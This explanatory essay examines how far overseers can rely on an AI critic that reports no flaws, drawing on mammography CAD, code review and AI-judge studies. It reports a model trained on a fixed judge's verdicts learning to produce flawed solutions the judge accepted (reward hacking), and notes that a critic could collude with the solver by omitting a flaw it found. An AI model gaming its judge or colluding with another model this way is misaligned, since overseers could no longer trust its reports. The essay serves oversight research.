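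An overseer who knows how many attempts the critic rejected, as well as how many it accepted, can estimate what share are sound. If the critic accepts 10.7% of all attempts, and is known to accept 10% of flawed ones and 80% of sound ones, the sound share is (0.107 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 1%. The overseer couldn't calculate this from an accepted attempt alone. The estimate is sensitive to small errors in the critic's measured rates, because a critic that actually accepted 10.7% of flawed attempts would accept 10.7% of all attempts even if none were sound.

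When problems vary in difficulty, retrying until an answer is accepted can increase the share of accepted answers that are flawed. Suppose half of the problems are easy and half are hard, and 50% of attempts at the easy ones are sound, compared with 1% at the hard ones. After one attempt at each problem, 27% of the accepted answers are flawed. After up to 50 attempts, 52% are flawed, because the system now has an accepted answer to nearly every hard problem. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) uses a similar model of easy and hard tasks. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) raises the same concern about training data, since many attempts let through flawed solutions to problems that the model can hardly solve.

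*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes checking one attempt several times from checking several attempts once each. Repeated checks of the same attempt add little if they share the same mistakes, as they did for mathematical proofs. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers in one set of mathematics problems got past at least six of eight AI judges. In such a case, a majority vote can increase the share of accepted work that is flawed. It does so if it raises the acceptance rate of flawed attempts by a larger factor than that of sound ones. This condition held for the mathematics problems but not for a set of science questions.

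### Work revised or trained against the critic

If an author uses a critic's objections to revise the work, the critic's recall on the remaining flaws can fall, even if the author is honest. Suppose 200 of 1,000 programs have a bug, and the critic reports 140 of the bugs. The authors repair all 140 without adding new ones and submit the programs again. If the critic misses the same 60 bugs again, it finds nothing, and its recall on the revised programs is zero.

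The revisions still reduced the share of buggy programs from 20% to 6%, but the critic's reporting no flaws in the final programs is no reason to lower the estimate further. An overseer who started from 6% and applied the ratio of 0.375 from the first worked example would put the risk at 2.3%, counting the benefit of the same review twice.

OpenAI's contractors deliberately kept bugs that a critic had missed. Training can have a similar effect on a larger scale, because a model rewarded whenever a critic or judge accepts its work can learn to produce such errors without anyone intending it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems using a weaker judge's verdicts as the reward. The judge did not change during training, but its verdicts became steadily less accurate on the model's new solutions because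 it accepted more incorrect ones. The model's rewards kept rising after its accuracy had started to fall.

A miss rate measured on the model's early solutions would therefore have understated the miss rate on its later ones. In a second version of the experiment, the team also trained a critic to argue against each solution. The judge's accuracy stayed stable for much longer, and the model correctly solved 74.7% of held-out problems at its peak, compared with 72.6% without the critic. Training with the true answers as the reward gave 77.3%.

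The critic had an incentive to win even when the solution was correct, and it learned to persuade the judge too easily when its critiques had no length limit. In a post about the study, Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that the limit may also keep the critic from presenting some substantive objections, so the judge could miss subtle flaws. They add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win. A critic that colluded with the solver could leave out a flaw it had found.

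## People who take no reported flaw as approval

People may read work differently once they know that a critic found no flaws in it. Many institutions nevertheless count the critic and a human reader as two separate safeguards, because the reader may still find a flaw that the critic leaves out. Some of the clearest measurements of how readers respond come from breast cancer screening, where software has marked suspicious areas on X-ray images since the late 1990s.

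### Cancers that the software left unmarked

A mammogram on which detection software marks nothing is equivalent to a critique that reports no flaws. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) tested how British screening staff read mammograms on which such software had failed, in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. Twenty readers each examined the films and a printout of the software's marks for 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer, and decided whether to recall each woman for further tests. The team chose the cases so that the software had marked the cancer in only 10 of the 30. In 11 it had marked only other places, and in nine it had marked nothing.

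The readers recalled only 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% in an earlier trial of the same software. The team couldn't tell whether the software had misled them or the cancers were unusually hard to see, so it had 19 other readers examine the same cases without the software.

| Cases | Recalled by readers with the software | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
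| Cancer, marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, some marks | 8% | 13% |
| No cancer, no marks | 6% | 12% |

The cancers were hard to detect. Six experienced readers re-examined them, knowing where each one was, and the team concluded from their answers that six of the 30 were probably undetectable on a mammogram. Excluding those six cancers, readers with the software recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without it.

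One explanation for the difference is that the readers had learned to take the absence of marks as a sign that a mammogram showed no cancer. All 20 had used the software in the earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases included six to 11 unmarked mammograms without cancer and at most two with it. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked mammograms showed cancer. The readers don't seem to have noticed the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial because fewer of them were distracting.

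The two groups may also have differed from the start. The team planned the second experiment only after seeing the results of the first, so it could not assign readers at random. The group with the software included more radiologists (12 of 20, compared with 6 of 19), so a lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. But this group also recalled fewer healthy women and fewer of the correctly marked cancers, where the software should have helped, so its readers may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. The odds of recalling a correctly marked cancer were 2.1 times as high for readers without the software. For unmarked cancers, leaving out the six undetectable ones, the odds were 2.4 times as high. A general difference between the groups could account for much of the gap on unmarked cancers, although the difference on correctly marked cancers was not statistically significant.

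Other evidence suggests that at least some of the effect is real. In the earlier trial, the same readers saw every case both with and without the software. It had no net effect on how many cancers they recalled, but it made them more likely to decide correctly about healthy women whose films they had been unsure about. Alberdi and colleagues suspect that the absence of marks reassured the readers. According to the trade site AuntMinnieEurope, a further analysis of the trial found that whether the software helped or hurt depended on the reader's sensitivity and the difficulty of the case. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) also cites laboratory experiments in which people missed more cancers when the software failed to mark them than when they had no software.

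Alberdi and colleagues suggest that an unmarked film could lead a reader to stop searching too early, or to dismiss something suspicious they had noticed because the software didn't mark it. The software's makers intended it only to draw attention to areas, not to judge whether they were harmless. But it marked so many healthy films that the absence of marks could be more informative than their presence, so it may be reasonable for readers to give that absence some weight. In the experiment, readers with the software recalled half as many healthy women with unmarked films as readers without it, which is a real benefit if the software caused it.

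Spelling and grammar checkers had a similar effect on skilled writers. In an experiment published in 2005, Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems, and his colleagues asked 65 students to correct a business letter in Microsoft Word, 37 of them with the spelling and grammar checker on. The letter contained five errors that the checker marked, five that it missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out", and five correct passages that it marked as wrong. Among students with high verbal test scores, those with the checker on left nearly twice as many of the missed errors in the letter as those with it off. They did no better on these errors than students with lower scores.

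The San Mateo Daily Journal reported total errors for 33 undergraduates. High scorers averaged 5 errors without the checker and 16 with it, while low scorers averaged 12.3 without it and 17 with it. These totals include all errors, so they don't show how much of the increase came from errors the checker didn't mark.

### Developers who start from an AI review

A critic that reports some flaws may leave others unreported. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, measured how such omissions affect experienced developers. They planted 48 issues, ranging from duplicated code to logic bugs, in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. The developers wrote a third of the reviews from scratch, a third starting from a review by GPT-4, and a third starting from a review that covered every planted issue, which the researchers had written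 but presented as automatically generated.

GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted issues on average. One issue GPT-4 missed was a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16. Developers who started from the reviews ended with a median of 50%, the same as developers who started from nothing. If they had found half of the issues GPT-4 missed, they would have ended with about 71%, but they added about eight percentage points, or roughly one in seven of the missed issues. The comparison is rough because it mixes an average with medians and because the issues GPT-4 missed may have been harder for people too.

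The developers mostly commented on the lines that GPT-4 had already commented on. Reviews written from scratch covered 484 different lines in total, while reviews that started from GPT-4's covered 371. The assisted reviews reported more issues on average (11.8 compared with 7.7), but only the number of minor issues rose, not the number of serious ones.

Developers who received the complete review kept almost all its comments, but they saved no time, because they checked each comment against the code. They can use a comment to find the code they need to check, but they have no such hint when the review misses a bug. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* shows that review agents are now far better than GPT-4 was. They therefore leave fewer bugs for people to find, but developers who know this also have more reason to stop looking.

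Starting from GPT-4's review did not make the developers more confident. In *Looks Fine to Me*, however, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found high confidence when code had passed automatic checks. Their 36 participants, who had at least basic Python skills, completed six small programming tasks with an AI agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the checks did not detect. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

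Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the study has a result. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 they missed. In the first round of tasks, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't, so it was of little use for telling whether a defect remained.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In one task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed this, because the balance should have been zero. Participants obtained evidence that exposed the flaw in 35 cases, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

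One participant said of their own tests and the automatic checks that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". But every participant had the checks, so the study can't show how confident participants would have been without them.

### Research that turns up no contradiction

People can also read too much into their own failure to find a flaw. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) begins by reanalysing a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model answered difficult questions better than either could alone. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Participants were most accurate when they had sent none. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and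 otherwise accepted the model's. They found no such pattern on questions about long stories, which participants didn't have time to read in full.

This strategy can produce high scores without real checking. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and guesses a quarter of the others correctly, for a score of 55. A model answers 60% correctly, both on the questions the person knows and on the rest. If the person answers the 40 and accepts the model's answers to the rest, together they score 76. With a model that is right 95% of the time, they score 97, and all three errors are in answers the person accepted but couldn't judge. On questions so hard that the person knows none of the answers, the pair is exactly as accurate as the model.

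In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants first gave a probability for each question's two possible answers, then saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final probability. Half also received suggestions from GPT-4 on what to research.

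Participants with the suggestions answered 73% of the questions correctly, and those without answered 74% correctly. GPT-4 answered 75% correctly, so someone who always accepted its answer would have done at least as well without doing any research.

The research helped somewhat, since participants moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. But their average confidence in its wrong answers still rose, and it rose further after they did the research. If people weigh evidence correctly, their average log-odds for wrong answers should fall or stay the same, because evidence favours the truth on average. The experiment included only 12 wrong answers, so the available evidence may have been unusually misleading, but the participants' explanations suggest a simpler cause. Many became more confident because they had found nothing against the answer. One wrote that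 there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

Finding no contradiction would be good evidence that GPT-4 is right only if the research was likely to expose a wrong answer. Experts judged that only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions for the questions it got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Suppose a participant would find an apparent contradiction for 20% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Finding none should then reduce the chance that GPT-4 is wrong only from 25% to 22%.

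### Answers rated "flawless"

To test how reliable one person's favourable verdict is, McAleese and colleagues had a version of CriticGPT criticise ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor agreed that the critique had identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

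The critic selected the answers in the first group, so problems were probably more common there. We therefore can't conclude that a critique makes a reviewer four times as good at finding problems. A fair test of the critiques' effect would give the same answers to two groups of reviewers and show the critiques to only one group.

The comparison also doesn't show which method finds more problems overall. If the critic objects to a fifth of the "flawless" answers and contractors confirm 24% of those objections, they downgrade 4.8% of these answers. Second contractors who reread every answer would downgrade 6%. The critic finds more only if it objects to over a quarter of the answers, though either way it saves people from rereading the rest.

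An overseer who takes no reported flaw as approval needs to know how many of the answers in which the critic found no problem were actually flawed. The exercise doesn't show this, because the contractors in the first group did not review those answers.

### The proof that OpenAI withdrew

Experts can also accept a flawed proof when the argument is at the limit of what they can check. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians released First Proof, ten research problems whose solutions they had not published. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and published the attempted proofs on 14 February. On 20 February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had initially believed its proof of problem 2 was likely correct, but had concluded it was wrong after reading the official commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. It still thought at least five of the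 other proofs had a high chance of being correct.

According to OpenAI, experts gave feedback on some of the proofs, and staff then asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them. Staff also passed material between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts. OpenAI's account does not specify which of these steps the proof of problem 2 went through, how ChatGPT responded to it, or whether an expert in the field had read it before publication. The episode is therefore not a known case of an AI critic misleading experts by reporting no flaws.

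The episode shows how little a reader can infer from a general description of checking. If staff pick the proof that looks best to them, they may pick the one whose error is hardest to see. A model's approval isn't conclusive either, since even the critic that best distinguished valid from invalid proofs in Kong and colleagues' benchmark accepted about a quarter of the invalid ones.

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof Second Batch* that they did not grade the first ten solutions, but left their correctness to informal discussion among mathematicians. For the second batch, in June 2026, they ran four AI systems themselves and had two or three expert referees judge each of the 39 solutions. The referees often found that a solution covered the routine parts in meticulous detail but skimmed over the hardest steps. Some solutions appealed to "standard arguments"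 without giving any, or cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. A reader who checks a sample of steps in such a proof will mostly see careful work, and may wrongly conclude that the rest is as careful.

### Searching less, trusting too much and counting silence twice

People can go wrong in three ways after a critic finds nothing, and each needs a different correction. One is to search less than they would have alone. The developers in Tufano and colleagues' study seem to have done this, even though their confidence did not rise. Looking at more of the code would have improved their reviews.

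People can also search, find nothing and become more confident than the search justifies. Recchia and colleagues' participants spent about 20 minutes on each question, so telling them to make an effort would not have solved the problem. They needed a better idea of how often their research would expose a wrong answer. Mammogram readers make a similar mistake when they dismiss a suspicious area because the software did not mark it, giving the missing mark more weight than their own observation.

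The third error is to count a person's approval as independent of the critic's. The mammography experiment shows two reasons it might not be. Readers working without the software recalled 90% of the cancers it marked correctly but only 46% of those it left unmarked, so the same cancers were hard for both. Readers who knew the software had marked nothing recalled even fewer of the unmarked cancers.

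When the critic in the first worked example reports no flaws, the risk of a flaw falls from 20% to 8.6%. Suppose a person then reads the work and also finds nothing. The table shows the remaining risk if that person misses flaws at different rates taken from the mammography experiment.

| How the second reader behaves | Flawed items missed | Sound items passed | Risk after both find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
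| Misses flaws independently of the critic | 32% | 86% | 3.4% |
| Works alone but finds the same flaws hard | 54% | 88% | 5.4% |
| Also knows that the critic found nothing | 79% | 94% | 7.3% |

An overseer who assumes independence would put the risk at 3.4%, but it could be more than twice that. In the last row, the person's approval adds very little to the critic's. These rates come from a set of cases that the researchers filled with the software's failures, and the last row may partly reflect the difference between the two groups of readers. The figures for code or proofs could be better or worse.

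The same error can occur without a second person. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants asked the coding agent to check its own work. The agent had introduced the defect, so its review could repeat the original mistake, as can happen when a model checks its own proof.

### An experiment with a silent critic

None of these studies measures confidence in two groups given the same flawed work, one with an AI critic that reports no flaws and one without a critic. The study by Tufano and colleagues comes closest, but GPT-4's reviews always reported something. Readers in the mammography experiments did have an aid that flagged nothing, but those experiments did not use language models or assign readers at random.

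In a direct test, researchers would run a critic on many works, some sound and some with known flaws, and keep those on which it reported nothing. They would then randomly assign reviewers either to review these works without hearing about a critic or to be told first that the critic had found nothing. Both groups would report any flaws they found and estimate the probability that each work was flawed. The researchers would also record how long reviewers spent and which parts they examined, to distinguish the effects of searching less from those of misplaced confidence.

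The reviewers should know the critic's record before they start, or the experiment will mostly measure their general opinion of AI. The record also shows how much trust is justified. If 8.6% of the works the critic passes are flawed, reviewers who estimate the risk at 8% before reading a work are interpreting the critic's silence correctly, while those who estimate it at 2% trust it too much. The experiment needs the sound works because a critic's silence can also help people by making them less likely to reject good work.

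Such an experiment would need nearly 400 reviews of flawed work per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of flawed works that reviewers catch. If only 8.6% of the works were flawed, each group would need about 4,500 reviews in total. Researchers would probably have to include a higher proportion of flawed works than is normal among those the critic passes, as Alberdi and colleagues did with cancers. They would then have to consider whether reviewers had noticed the difference.

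### Remedies

One remedy is to have people review the work before they see the critique. Tufano and colleagues recommend this for code but did not test it. Patterson and Kunar cite a laboratory study in which people detected cancers best when they examined each image first without the software's marks and then with them. Telling people to do this may not be enough, because Alberdi and colleagues' experiments, like the trial that preceded them, told readers to examine the films before looking at the marks. A review tool could enforce the order by hiding the critique until the reviewer has submitted a first verdict.

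Even requiring reviewers to record a verdict first won't help much if they have no basis for one. Participants in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues recorded a probability before they saw GPT-4's answer, and they still became more confident in its wrong answers. They knew little about the subjects, so they had little reason to stick to their first estimates.

The wording of a null critique may also matter. Patterson and Kunar ran four experiments with a total of 152 people who had no medical training. Each person examined 300 mammograms, 30 of them with an added image of a cancer. Simulated software flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images. In two experiments, the unflagged images had no message. In the other two, they were labelled either "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

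The explicit message gave participants no extra information, because the software had flagged the same images either way. In both versions, 5.3% of the unflagged images showed a cancer, compared with 10% of all images. But when every image had a message, participants missed more cancers overall, and the gap in miss rates between flagged and unflagged cancers was wider. Each experiment used different participants, and none included a group without the software, so the size of the effect on real radiologists is unknown.

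These results are a reason to be wary of review tools that display "no issues found" or a green tick. Without such a message, though, the overseer can't tell whether the review found nothing or never ran. A tool could list the files it checked and the kinds of flaw it looked for, without marking the work as free of flaws.

Warnings have a mixed record. Patterson and Kunar cite an experiment in which people relied less on the software's marks when the researchers described it as more fallible. But Recchia and colleagues told their participants that GPT-4 was sometimes wrong, and Dissanayake and colleagues told theirs that the checks were incomplete. Many participants in these two studies still accepted wrong answers or defective code with confidence. Neither study had a group without a warning, so the warnings may have helped somewhat.

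Overseers could also receive the critic's measured error rates. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (Branch, Williams and colleagues, 2022) tested whether 28 radiologists could use such figures. For each hypothetical mammogram, the radiologists were told how common cancer was in the group of patients, how often the software flagged images with cancer and images without it, and whether it had flagged this one. They then estimated the chance of cancer without seeing the image.

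The radiologists' estimates of the chance of cancer were often far off. Some trials described software that flags every cancer, so an unflagged mammogram could not show one, yet the radiologists still gave a chance above zero. They also ignored the false-alarm rate when the software had flagged nothing, although a high rate can make the absence of a flag worthless as evidence, as with the critic that objected to 97% of all items.

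The radiologists mostly overestimated the risk, so they trusted the software's negative results too little, at least when they had only numbers to judge by. For the same reason, telling an overseer that a critic has "95% recall" is unlikely to produce the right level of trust. A simpler figure would be the share of works the critic passed that later turned out to be flawed, although Branch and colleagues did not test this.

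Recchia and colleagues tested two aids meant to give people more to think about. In a preliminary experiment with 192 participants, GPT-3.5 alone answered 75% of the questions correctly, and people who could consult it answered 69% correctly. People who also saw arguments for both possible answers reached 73%, which was not significantly different from GPT-3.5 alone. The research suggestions in the main experiment didn't improve results overall either, and first-wave participants who received them did worse. Both aids came from models that are now very old, so better arguments or suggestions might help more.

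Feedback on past mistakes seems to help people find flaws more than it corrects their confidence. Halfway through their study, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks. The share of hidden defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were about as likely as before to do some extra checking, but their checks more often exposed the defect and they more often recognised it. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Their confidence in the solutions they got wrong stayed high, falling from 4.12 to 3.94 out of 5.

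A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When a task with a hidden defect came immediately after one in which the checks had failed, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed one of 11. The second group had only six people, so the difference could be much smaller than it looks. If it holds up, the effect of an occasional reminder that a critic can miss flaws would soon wear off. Overseers could regularly add works with known flaws that the critic has missed to the ones people review, and afterwards show reviewers which of these they accepted.
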